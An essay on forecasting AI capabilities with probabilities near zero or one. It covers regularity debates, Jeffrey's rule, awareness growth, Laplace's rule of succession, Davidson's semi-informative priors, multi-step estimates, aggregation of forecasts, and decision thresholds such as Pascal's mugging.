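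The defenders reply that these arguments rely on unwarranted assumptions. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, rejects the assumption that starting the sequence of coin tosses one toss later leaves the probability of all heads unchanged. Bottazzi and Katz (2020), in *Infinite Lotteries, Spinners, and the Applicability of Hyperreals*, add that nobody can toss a coin forever, so a sequence of tosses numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on is only one possible model. In another, the number of tosses is an infinite hyperreal N, and the probability of all heads is 1/2ᴺ. After the first toss, N − 1 tosses remain, and the probability that those are all heads is twice as high. This is not a contradiction, because the two runs have different lengths.

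This is a good reply to Williamson's argument as a proof, but it gives up the idea that an endless series of tosses that starts now is just like one that starts a second from now. That idea does seem right, and most people would want to keep it.

Another objection, made by Easwaran, is that infinitesimals are too precise because they have more structure than people's credences do. He thinks ordinary numbers are enough if we also keep track of which outcomes a person considers possible. The dart's landing on a particular point and a contradiction both have a probability of zero, but the person considers only the first possible.

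Alexander Pruss objects that nothing could determine which infinitesimal is right. If one person gives each point some infinitesimal probability and another gives it half as much, no evidence favors either. Pruss also claims to prove that such differences need not affect anyone's decisions. Bottazzi and Katz answer that the alternative probabilities Pruss constructs are "external", meaning they lie outside the part of Robinson's system to which the theorems about ordinary numbers carry over.

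Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and Non-Archimedean Approaches to Uniform Processes*, also argue that the critics' own approach is open to the charge of arbitrariness. They list the usual assumptions about a perfectly fair spinner, a pointer that can stop at any angle, and find that no combination of them determines a single mathematical model, with or without infinitesimals. A modeler can use ordinary probabilities and have the spinner behave identically under every rotation, or give up that symmetry for some rotations so that every outcome has a positive probability. Infinitesimals are therefore a respectable choice, but it is harder to argue that rationality requires them.

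Philosophers who keep ordinary numbers for probabilities have their own problem if they also want to say that a possible event is more likely than an impossible one. In *Primitive conditional probabilities, subset relations and comparative regularity*, Joshua Thong imagines drawing a number at random between 0 and 1. He compares the event that it falls between 0.8 and 0.9, including both ends, with the event that it falls between 0.1 and 0.2, including 0.1 but not 0.2. Someone who thinks every possible outcome is more likely than an impossible one should be very slightly more confident in the first event. But both events have a probability of exactly 0.1, each has a probability of one half given that one of them happens, and neither contains the other, so none of these facts explains the extra confidence.

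Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, shows that four claims, each with some appeal, can't all be true:

1. Rational credences are ordinary real numbers.
2. Whether a rational person is more confident in one event than in another depends only on her numerical credences, including conditional ones, and on how the events are related as sets, such as whether one contains the other.
3. If her credence in one event is higher than her credence in another, given that at least one of them happens, she is more confident in it.
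4. For a lottery over the whole numbers, there are two particular ways of ranking the events by confidence, and a rational person could have either.

Someone who gives up the claim about real numbers can use infinitesimals. If she instead gives up the claim about what confidence depends on, she has to accept that her numbers don't fully describe how confident she is.

None of this gives an AI forecaster a reason to assign a probability of zero, or an infinitesimal one. In *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, Pruss (2021) says that endless coin tosses and perfect spinners don't come up in scientific practice, and argues that ordinary probabilities can preserve "enough" regularity for the cases that do. A point on the dartboard has probability zero because it is one of infinitely many equally likely outcomes, whereas the question of whether an AI system passes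 by 2030 has only two possible outcomes.

### Results that are already in

A forecast can also reach one because the event has happened. Until OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a newspaper reader could reasonably doubt that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. Would that reader now be correct to give it a probability of one?

Conditionalization implies that some propositions deserve a probability of one, because it makes people certain of whatever they take as evidence. If someone takes as evidence that OpenAI found a solution, their certainty conflicts with the logical and metaphysical versions of regularity, because OpenAI might never have found one. Easwaran notes that it need not conflict with the doxastic version, since a person who learns something can stop treating its falsehood as a possibility.

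Williamson goes further in *E = K, but what about R?*, where he defends the view that a person's evidence is everything she knows. On this view, the probability of a claim on her evidence is its probability given everything she knows, so anything she knows has a probability of one. That includes what she has learned about history and from the news, as well as what she sees for herself.

Williamson's view is less dogmatic than it sounds, because people can lose knowledge as well as gain it. When they do, a proposition's probability can fall from one, which conditionalization alone would never allow. Suppose the reader knows that AI has solved the problem, and then a newspaper mistakenly reports that mathematicians have found a fatal error. She may reasonably stop believing in the solution. She would then no longer know about it, and its probability on her evidence could fall below one even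 though the proof is correct.

People can't always tell what they know, which is a difficulty for Williamson's view. He gives the example of a zoo visitor who sees a mule painted to look like a zebra. The visitor thinks he knows that he saw a zebra, but he doesn't, because it isn't true. Similarly, a person who reads a convincing hoax about an AI breakthrough may feel exactly the same as someone who reads a true report. Yet the claim has a probability of one only for the reader of the true report, and only if she knows it. Williamson replies that other theories of evidence face the same problem. Limiting evidence to people's own experiences wouldn't help, because people are often unsure about those too.

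His view might even justify a probability of zero for some future capabilities. He thinks people can come to know things that their earlier evidence made only probable. For example, someone who draws only red balls from an urn, putting each one back, can sometimes come to know after enough draws that all the balls are red. If people can know some facts about the future in a similar way, someone might know at 11 p.m. that AI will not have replaced every surgeon by midnight. The probability that AI will have replaced them all by then would be zero.

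But a forecaster in a dispute about AI can't defend her zero by saying she knows the capability won't arrive, because the other side disputes that she knows it. Feeling sure is a poor test of knowledge. In the IARPA tournament, 16% of the forecasts that people made with complete certainty were wrong, and those forecasters presumably thought they knew.

### Jeffrey's rule

Jeffrey's rule, which treats the evidence itself as uncertain, avoids giving it a probability of one. The philosopher C. I. Lewis had argued that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Observation in Science* credits Jeffrey with showing how to do what Lewis thought was impossible. If E is the evidence and H is the hypothesis, the rule is

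new P(H) = P(H given E) × new P(E) + P(H given not-E) × new P(not-E)

Let E be the claim that AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and let H be the claim that AI will help solve another Millennium Prize Problem within a year. Suppose the reader gives H a probability of 40% if E is true and 5% if E is false. After seeing a headline, she is 90% sure of E. She then learns that a computer has checked every step of the proof, which makes her 99.9% sure. Finally, she reads the mistaken report of an error, and her credence in E falls to 20%.

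| What she has read | Credence in E | Credence in H |
|---|---|---|
| A headline | 90% | 36.5% |
| News of the computer check | 99.9% | 39.97% |
| A mistaken report of an error | 20% | 12% |

If she had instead become certain of E after the computer check, her credence in H would have been 40%. Remaining slightly uncertain changes her credence in H by only 0.03 percentage points. For most purposes, she can treat a well-established result as certain and skip the arithmetic.

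The rule doesn't determine how far a headline should raise her credence in E, so she needs some other way to judge how reliable the report is. It also works only if 40% and 5% are still the right conditional credences after she has read the news. If the article explains that the AI used a method that would also work on other prize problems, 40% is too low. Conditionalization has the same limitation. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey says it is the right way to update only if the person fully believes the evidence and the evidence's relevance to everything else hasn't changed.

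### Capabilities nobody has thought of

A mathematician in 1900 would not have understood a bet that a computer would one day perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which began in 1959, so she had no credence in that proposition. Calling her credence zero would be misleading, because someone with zero credence in an event has considered it and ruled it out, and by the betting argument should be willing to sell a bet on it for nothing.

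In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek distinguishes two ways to violate regularity. A person can give probability zero to something she considers possible, or she can give it no probability at all. He thinks a rational person may do either. A capability that nobody has imagined is a more extreme case, because it isn't among the possibilities anyone considers.

Conditionalization doesn't apply here, since it needs an earlier credence to revise. Steele and Stefánsson explain in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that the rule covers learning that a proposition is true only if the person had already entertained it. One proposed extension, Reverse Bayesianism, requires her to keep the ratios between her old credences unchanged when she adds a new possibility.

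Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI will come first from an American company (75%) or a Chinese one (25%). She then realizes that the American government might build it first, and gives this 15%. If she keeps the three-to-one ratio between the companies, the American one gets 63.75% and the Chinese one 21.25%. Her total for the United States rises from 75% to 78.75%, just because she thought of another way for Americans to do it. If her 75% reflected America's lead in computer chips, she might sensibly take the whole 15% from American companies, leaving them 60% and Chinese companies 25%.

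Anna Mahtani, in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a problem for Reverse Bayesianism and argues that no plausible restriction on the rule gives the right results. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, uses counterexamples from Mahtani to argue that responding to a change in awareness has two stages. A person must first work out how their set of possibilities has changed, and only then can they apply a rule for spreading their credences over it.

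De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that ordinary Bayesianism is well suited to handling new possibilities because, roughly, becoming aware of something new means dividing old possibilities more finely. De Canson also rejects the objection that the theory can handle new possibilities only with a "catchall" proposition, such as "something I haven't thought of", and that catchalls are defective.

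Catchalls are useful in forecasting AI. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% probability to AGI arriving this century through larger language models, 5% through brain emulation, 15% through some method that nobody has yet invented, and 30% to its not arriving this century. Her 15% covers all uninvented methods, though she has no separate credence in any particular one. When a researcher invents one, the forecaster can give it part of the 15%.

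A forecaster who divides the whole 100% among AGI from language models, AGI from brain emulation and no AGI this century gives AGI from a new method a probability of exactly zero, even if she never considered that possibility. People make the same mistake when they conclude that AGI is impossible because every known approach will fail.

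## How can a forecaster estimate a small probability instead of writing zero?

A forecaster who agrees not to write zero still has to choose a number, which could be anything from one in a hundred to one in a billion or less. She can base it on how long people have tried without success, multiply the probabilities of the steps that success would take, or combine several people's estimates. Each method can accidentally produce a probability of zero or one.

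### Counting failures

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the Sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown success rate, and assumed that before the first trial every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely. His answer, the rule of succession, also works for a long run of failures. After n failures, the probability of at least one success in the next m trials is

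m/(n + m + 1)

Researchers usually date the field of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then counts as a failed attempt at AGI, n is 70, and the probability of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

The formula can be derived from n + 1 random numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the unknown success rate. Each of the others represents one trial, which succeeds if its number is below that rate. All n trials fail only if the first number is the smallest, and since each number is equally likely to be the smallest, the chance of that is 1/(n + 1). So the probability of 70 failures in a row is 1/71, and the probability of 80 is 1/81. Someone who has seen 70 failures should give ten more failures a probability of (1/81)/(1/71) = 71/81, which leaves 10/81 for at least one success.

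Laplace's rule of succession is meant for people who know only how many times an event has and hasn't happened. Laplace used it to calculate odds of about 1.8 million to one that the Sun would rise the next day, then added that anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons should be far more confident.

### What counts as a trial?

After 70 years of failure, the choice of time unit hardly changes the ten-year forecast. It is 120/961, or 12.5%, if the trials are months instead of years, and 1/9, or 11%, if they are decades.

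A trial can be a fixed amount of research instead of a stretch of time. If people do as much AI research in the next ten years as in the last 70, this gives a forecast of about 50%. Davidson used several versions of Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of AGI arriving between 2020 and 2036. Yearly trials gave 20%, while counting each year of work by one researcher as a trial gave 71%. Starting the yearly count in 1800 gave 7%, and starting it in 2000, around when he thinks enough computing power to match a brain may have become affordable, gave 43%.

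The starting prior causes a bigger problem, because ambitious research projects almost never succeed as fast as it implies. Laplace's assumption gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, so a forecaster using it with yearly trials in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. With monthly trials, the ten-year figure would have been 99%.

Laplace's rule works as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the real trials began. Davidson's solution is to add more imaginary failures. With one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures, the first trial has a probability of 1 in 300. If the first trial has a probability of 1/N and there is one imaginary success, the probability of success in the next m trials after n failures is

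m/(N + n + m − 1)

For N = 300 and 70 failed years, the ten-year forecast is 10/379, or 2.6%. The Jeffreys prior, equivalent to half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure, gives about 6%. The same 70 failures can lead to a forecast of 12%, 6% or 2.6%, depending on the forecaster's prior.

### The certainty hidden in Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule never gives a probability of zero to success by a particular date, but if the trials go on forever, it does give a probability of zero to never succeeding. The chance of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero as n grows, so eventual success has a probability of one. Even after a million years of failure, the rule would still give AGI a probability of one of arriving eventually. It would do the same for perpetual motion machines, despite centuries of failed attempts to build them.

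The certainty of eventual success comes from the starting assumption. Laplace spread his credence evenly over infinitely many success rates, so each single rate has a probability of zero. That includes a rate of exactly zero, which is the success rate if AGI is impossible. Every rate above zero leads to success sooner or later. Adding imaginary failures makes low rates more likely but still gives a rate of exactly zero no probability.

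The repair is to give "impossible" a separate positive weight, w, at the start. After n failures under Laplace's prior, this weight becomes

w / (w + (1 − w)/(n + 1))

Suppose the initial weight on "impossible", w, is 10%. After 70 failures, that weight rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/71), or 89%. Compared with giving "impossible" no weight, this lowers the ten-year forecast from 12% to 1.4% and the probability that AGI ever arrives from 100% to 11%. If w were 1%, the weight after 70 failures would be 42% and the ten-year forecast 7%. Few people could say whether 1% or 10% was the right weight in 1956, but the choice changes the forecast by a factor of five.

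The weight on "impossible" rises so steeply because Laplace's prior assigns a high probability to early success. Seventy failures are certain if AGI is impossible but have a probability of only 1/71 under the prior if it is possible, so they are 71 times as probable if AGI is impossible. They would be much less surprising under a prior that gave a long wait more probability. Every row of the table starts with a 10% weight on "impossible", and the rows differ in the probability of success in the first year.

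| Chance of success in the first year, if possible | Weight on "impossible" after 70 failures | AGI within ten years, if certainly possible | AGI within ten years, allowing for impossibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 89% | 12.3% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 49% | 11.2% | 5.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| 1 in 300 | 12% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In the last column, the forecaster who was most optimistic in 1956 is now more pessimistic than someone who began with 1 in 300. She expected AGI almost immediately, so when it didn't arrive, she concluded that it was probably impossible. Davidson found similar jumps in his own calculations and took them as a strong reason to reject any first-year probability above 1 in 20.

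In the bottom row, the forecast is low because it started low, and the failures barely change it. If the forecaster was sure that AGI was possible, she would have given it a 1% chance in its first ten years and would give it 0.9% in the next ten.

### Davidson's 8%

Davidson's report, published in March 2021, is now mainly of historical interest. His method ignores how far AI has come but draws on how long other ambitious projects took, which is why he called his priors "semi-informative".

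He began by looking for a sensible first-year probability. One comparison was with ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to develop. He listed 11 major advances, which took a median of 75 years. Another comparison was with the much rarer technologies that transformed work and society. He thought all these comparisons were fairly weak, but settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 in the middle.

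With one trial per year, 1 in 300 gave a 4% probability of AGI by 2036. He then defined a trial as a given percentage increase in the total research done so far, which raised the probability to 8%. Using the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems in place of research gave 15%. These probabilities were higher because he expected research and computing power to grow quickly.

For his final estimate, he gave each of the three kinds of trial a starting weight of 30% and the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights because no one had built AGI by 2020, and arrived at about 8%. The estimate ranged from 1% under more cautious assumptions to 18% under more aggressive ones.

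All three final estimates include a probability that AGI is impossible, which is 10% in the central and aggressive versions and 20% in the cautious one. Unlike Laplace's rule, they therefore don't imply that AGI is certain to arrive if effort keeps growing without limit. The separate figures of 4%, 8% and 15% come from models that do imply this.

Davidson concluded that the long record of failure to build AGI could not by itself justify a forecast much below 5% for 2036. Anyone who went lower was relying mostly on a belief that, even before research began, AGI should have been expected to take hundreds or thousands of years. This is a useful reply to the argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have been promising it since the 1950s.

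The method counts a year without AGI as a failure, whether AI progressed rapidly or not at all. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 should fall from 8% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would remain. The years up to then count as further failures, even though AI improved faster than most forecasters expected. He intended the result as a starting point to be adjusted for other evidence, and there is now a lot of it.

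### Multiplying ten steps

Counting failures ignores how AGI might come about. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders instead listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043 for transformative AGI to exist by then, meaning AI and robots that cheaply do nearly all human work. They reached their 0.4% by estimating the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
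|---|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| They invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| They massively expand chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail the work | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
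| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Multiplying the ten probabilities is correct if transformative AGI requires all ten steps and each probability is conditional on the steps before it. Critics disputed both assumptions.

Some critics said the list of steps left out other routes to AGI. Software and hardware can partly substitute for each other, so a much better algorithm could run cheaply even on disappointing chips. Critics also doubted that AGI needs a special breakthrough in fast learning, since developers already train many copies of a system in parallel. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had kept the steps general and allowed for a very wide range of computing needs. They firmly committed only to the claim that any such AGI by 2043 would almost certainly run on ordinary semiconductor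 chips.

A related complaint was that the list includes five ways for the work to be disrupted but none that would speed it up. A war might cut off the supply of chips, but it might also lead governments to spend heavily on AI. Sanders conceded that they had assigned no probability to extreme events that accelerate progress, and that doing so would give much higher numbers. This concession matters more than any of the individual percentages because it means the 0.4% estimate leaves out part of the probability it was supposed to measure.

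Other critics thought that the steps depended on one another more than the estimates reflected. Such dependence can greatly raise the combined probability. If ten independent steps each have a probability of 60%, the chance of all ten is 0.6%. But if the first has a probability of 60% and, once it succeeds, each of the others has a probability of 90% because the same advances help with all of them, the chance of all ten is 23%.

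Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had taken this into account. They said their 46% estimate for chip production would have been much lower if they had not assumed that the software already worked. They also pointed out that dependence can lower an estimate. In their view, a world close to AGI has a higher risk of war and strict regulation.

The war step shows how hard it is to do this consistently. Their 70% depended heavily on the danger of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where one company makes most of the world's advanced chips. But by that point in the list, people have expanded chip production enormously, and much of the new production might be outside Taiwan. When a critic raised this, Sanders agreed that they might have overestimated the risk from Taiwan.

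A third objection was that people add a little caution at every step and the caution multiplies. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the "multiple-stage fallacy" and argued that someone can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, including things that have happened. Doubling the odds at each of the ten steps would raise a 60% estimate to 75%, a 16% estimate to 28%, and a 95% estimate to 97%. Each change is modest, but together they raise the final probability from 0.4% to 3.3%.

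Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. They invited critics to enter their own numbers and predicted that few would get above 10%. To reach 10%, the ten probabilities would need a geometric mean of about 79%, compared with 58% for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates. Defenders of the method add that businesses use it successfully to estimate how many website visitors will buy something, and that Yudkowsky named the fallacy based on only two examples.

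A forecaster can test for this bias by listing ten separate routes to AGI, any one of which would be enough, instead of ten things that must all go right. If each route has a 20% chance of working and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 89%. Adding routes pushes the estimate towards one, just as adding requirements pushes it towards zero. If the two lists give very different estimates, she has misjudged how the items on at least one of them depend on each other.

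Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave transformative AGI a 41% probability by 2100, so their 0.4% for 2043 doesn't mean they thought it was impossible. A reader's own estimate for 2043 should be higher than 0.4% because, as discussed earlier, their method might be flawed.

### One zero among many forecasts

A forecaster can combine several people's estimates. The simplest ways are to take the average or the median. A third way is to convert each probability to odds and take the geometric mean, which means multiplying the n forecasters' odds together and taking the nth root. This is equivalent to averaging the log-odds.

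Suppose four people give a capability 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. The table shows how the combined forecast depends on a fifth person.

| Fifth forecast | Average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.6% | 2% | 1.6% |
| 1 in a million | 3.6% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 1 in a trillion | 3.6% | 2% | 0.03% |
| Zero | 3.6% | 2% | Zero |

Under the geometric mean, a single forecast of zero makes the combined forecast zero, however many other forecasters there are, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. A single forecast of 100% makes the combined forecast 100%, and if one person says zero and another says 100%, the calculation has no answer. Very small numbers can have nearly the same effect as zero. The person who says one in a trillion lowers the combined forecast to about 1 in 4,000, although nobody else went below 1 in 100.

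People use odds despite this because averages tend to be too cautious. Suppose three forecasters each start at 50%, find a different piece of evidence, and move to 10%. Their average is 10%, but someone who knew all three pieces of evidence and considered them independent would multiply the starting odds by 1/9 three times and reach 0.14%. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* cites a proof that a weighted average of different forecasts is miscalibrated even if every forecaster is well calibrated.

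A common correction is to push the combined forecast p towards the nearer extreme with the formula

δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

where δ (delta) and γ (gamma) are numbers that the analyst chooses, usually by checking old forecasts. With δ = 1 and γ = 2, a forecast of 10% becomes 1.2%. The formula leaves zero at zero and one at one, so it can't rescue a forecast that somebody has already vetoed.

One person's tiny probability should occasionally override the others. If the fifth person knows that the organizers have cancelled the test, the median would wrongly ignore her. But most zeros are small probabilities rounded down. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between 3% and 6% of the answers to four questions about human extinction were exactly zero, and most of the zeros came from superforecasters. The geometric mean would have been zero for all four questions.

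Analysts often drop the zeros or replace them with a small number. Dropping them removes the most sceptical forecasters, which raises the result. Replacing them makes the result depend on the number chosen. In the table, using 0.1% instead of one in a million changes the result by a factor of four. It is better to ask the forecasters what they meant.

A single zero won't make the median forecast zero, but a majority of zeros will. In Tetlock's surveys about new nuclear powers and changing borders, 65% of the answers were zeros, so the median of all the answers was zero. The average would still be above zero, but one person who carelessly answered 50% could raise it a lot.

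Discussion may not settle such differences. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of debate in the 2022 tournament, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views.

### Can people tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000?

All these methods assume that people can put sensible numbers on unlikely events. The most worrying evidence comes from a survey of several hundred members of the public, which Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute describes in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the experts' and the superforecasters' answers.

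The researchers then showed the same people eight or ten examples of unlikely events with known probabilities, but no new information about AI, and asked again. The median estimate for extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

The second answers weren't necessarily better. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the least likely examples from the list and found that several people were just choosing the lowest number listed. The second version also asked for odds instead of percentages, which may have made very small answers feel more natural. Whichever answers were closer to the truth, many of these people can't have had a settled credence for the survey to record.

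Experienced people can have the same trouble. Karger recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist. When the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%.

Experts and superforecasters may be less easily swayed than the public, since they have thought more about the subject or about probability. But when Karger gave the interview, the researchers had not yet repeated the experiment with either group.

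Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, note that psychologists have long known that estimates of tiny probabilities are unstable. People tend to overweight an unlikely event when a question draws their attention to it, and to ignore it otherwise. So just asking about a remote possibility can raise the estimate, while listing even less likely ones can lower it.

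Testing people's accuracy on unlikely events is difficult because those events rarely happen. Suppose one forecaster gives 1 in 1,000 to each of 1,000 independent events, and another gives each of them 1 in 100,000. If the first is right, there is a 37% chance that none of the events will happen, in which case the results will slightly favor the second. With 3,000 events, that chance falls to 5%. The biggest AI forecasting tournaments have asked a few hundred questions, and most of those were not about events this unlikely.

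Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest three remedies. Forecasters could practice on simulated worlds, where a computer can quickly produce thousands of rare events and show them how often they were right. They could use the log score, which gives an infinite penalty when an event forecast at zero happens. And they could break an unlikely event into a chain of conditional steps, so that they rarely have to judge a tiny probability directly. Three steps of 10% each, a probability people have some practice judging, multiply to 1 in 1,000, and five multiply to 1 in 100,000. The chain has the same weaknesses as the ten steps to transformative AGI, but other people can see and dispute each number.

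Another recommended method is for forecasters to start with a probability and choose the outcome that matches it, instead of choosing a probability for a given outcome. For example, a researcher could ask them which score on a coding test an AI system has only a one in 1,000 chance of beating next year. Most people find it easier to think about test scores than about very small fractions.

Nobody yet knows how well these remedies work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists finding better ways to elicit low probabilities as work the tournament left unfinished.

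People can distinguish small probabilities when they can calculate them. Anyone who knows the rules of two lotteries can work out which is harder to win, even if the chances are 1 in 10 million and 1 in 20 million. Forecasts of AI capabilities have no such rules, so a number like 1 in 100,000 is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it. A forecaster who has no model, only a feeling that something is very unlikely, would be more honest writing "below 1%" than choosing between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

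Lindley's urn can show whether the forecaster has a more precise probability in mind. A questioner could start with ten balls and add more, then on another day start with a billion and remove them, noting each time where she switches between betting on the red ball and betting on the AI capability. If she switches at about a thousand balls both times, her credence is probably close to 1 in 1,000. If she switches at a hundred the first time and ten million the second, her answer depends mostly on the starting number.

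## What should decision-makers do with a tiny or poorly founded probability?

When a forecaster replaces zero with a small probability, decision-makers still have to decide how to act on it. Suppose a bank would lose $10 billion if an AI system found a fast way to break its encryption by 2030. A second layer of encryption, costing $5 million, would prevent the whole loss. Without the second layer, the bank's expected loss is $10 billion multiplied by the probability that an AI system finds such a method by 2030.

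| Probability | Expected loss | Is the second layer worth $5 million? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion | Yes |
| 0.1% | $10 million | Yes |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 cent | No |
| Zero | Nothing | No |

One in a trillion is above zero, but it gives the bank only one cent's worth of reason to act. The second layer is worth buying if the probability is above $5 million divided by $10 billion, which is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. If it would prevent only half the loss, the probability would have to be above 0.1%. (A bank that such a loss would ruin might sensibly pay at lower probabilities too.)

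The bank therefore needs to know only whether the probability is above or below 1 in 2,000, not its precise value. A forecast of "above zero" or "below 1%" is too vague to settle this.

### Pascal's mugging

If the stakes are large enough, even a probability of one in a trillion can matter. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) retells Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks you for a little money and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. He is almost certainly lying, but if you think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he isn't, paying him gains you a million happy days on average. If you still refuse, he can promise more. The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven is reason enough to believe in God.

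You could argue that bigger promises are less believable. If someone multiplies his promise by ten and your credence that he will deliver falls by more than a factor of ten, his offer has become worse. Lowering your credence that fast is often sensible, but the rules of probability don't require it.

The philosopher David Kinney thinks the problem is a reason to allow probabilities of zero. In comments on an online forum, he worries that if every conceivable event has a positive probability, people will spend more and more to prevent less and less likely catastrophes. He could accept the mugger's kind of reasoning in principle if some events had a probability of zero.

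Kosonen discusses a similar proposal about gambling puzzles and objects that credences should respond only to evidence, not to a wish to avoid awkward decisions. The expense of believing the mugger doesn't make him more likely to be lying. If this is right, people who want to resist the mugger should change how they use small probabilities, not the probabilities themselves.

### Thresholds

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested ignoring very small probabilities when making decisions. He was trying to solve a puzzle now called the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if this happens on toss n, the player wins $2ⁿ. The chance of that is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length of game adds $1 to the expected prize. There are infinitely many possible lengths, so the expected prize is infinite, though few people would pay even $100 to play. If the player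 ignores every outcome with a probability below 1 in 10,000, only the first 13 tosses count, and the game is worth about $13.

Kosonen lists several proposed thresholds for ignoring small probabilities. The Comte de Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. The Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men aged 47 and 37. The philosopher Bradley Monton recently proposed 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks people may reasonably choose different thresholds.

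The choice of threshold matters for some AI forecasts. Bouchard thought the probability of AGI by the end of 2032 might be below 1 in 10,000. Someone who accepted that estimate could ignore the possibility of AGI by then under Buffon's threshold, but not under Monton's.

Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Buffon's man has about a 3.6% chance of dying within a year, which he shouldn't ignore when deciding whether to write a will. Suppose the bank gives a 10% probability to an AI system breaking its encryption in the next ten years, spread evenly over the decade, or about 1 in 36,500 for each day. If the bank applies Buffon's threshold to each day separately, it will ignore the whole 10%.

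One solution is to group all outcomes that are equally good or bad. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe another, tail discounting, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, but don't endorse it. Under this approach, a person ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at either end, except to break ties.

Kosonen shows that people who ignore small probabilities can pay for something they could have had for free. For example, lottery ticket A pays an enormous prize if you guess all seven numbers, and ticket B pays a modest prize if you guess at least five. You hold B, and you consider A worthless because you ignore its tiny chance of winning.

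If five of your guesses were right, A's chance would no longer be tiny, and you would want to swap B for A. But today you think you shouldn't swap, so you would pay a small fee to make the swap impossible, even though nobody was going to take ticket B from you. A government that ignores an unlikely AI capability might make the same mistake by paying to close an emergency program that it would want as soon as early signs of the capability appeared.

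Small probabilities can also add up across people. In another of Kosonen's examples, an asteroid is heading for Earth and many defense systems could try to stop it. Suppose there are 50,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of success. If every operator tries, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds. But if every operator follows Buffon's threshold, nobody tries. The operators could avoid this by considering their chance of success as a group, but then what each should do would depend on how many others there are, even if they could never affect one another.

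### The devil's 50,000 deals

Beckstead and Thomas explain why no simple rule for small probabilities seems right. In their example, you are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years. Most people would accept. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%.

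After 50,000 exchanges, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of life that works with a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹, so you will almost certainly die that night. Every exchange looked like an improvement, but hardly anyone would say that the last ticket is better than the first.

A theory of how to value risky choices must do one of three things:

- Be reckless, and give up any certain good for a minute chance of something sufficiently enormous.
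- Be timid, and sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
- Deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

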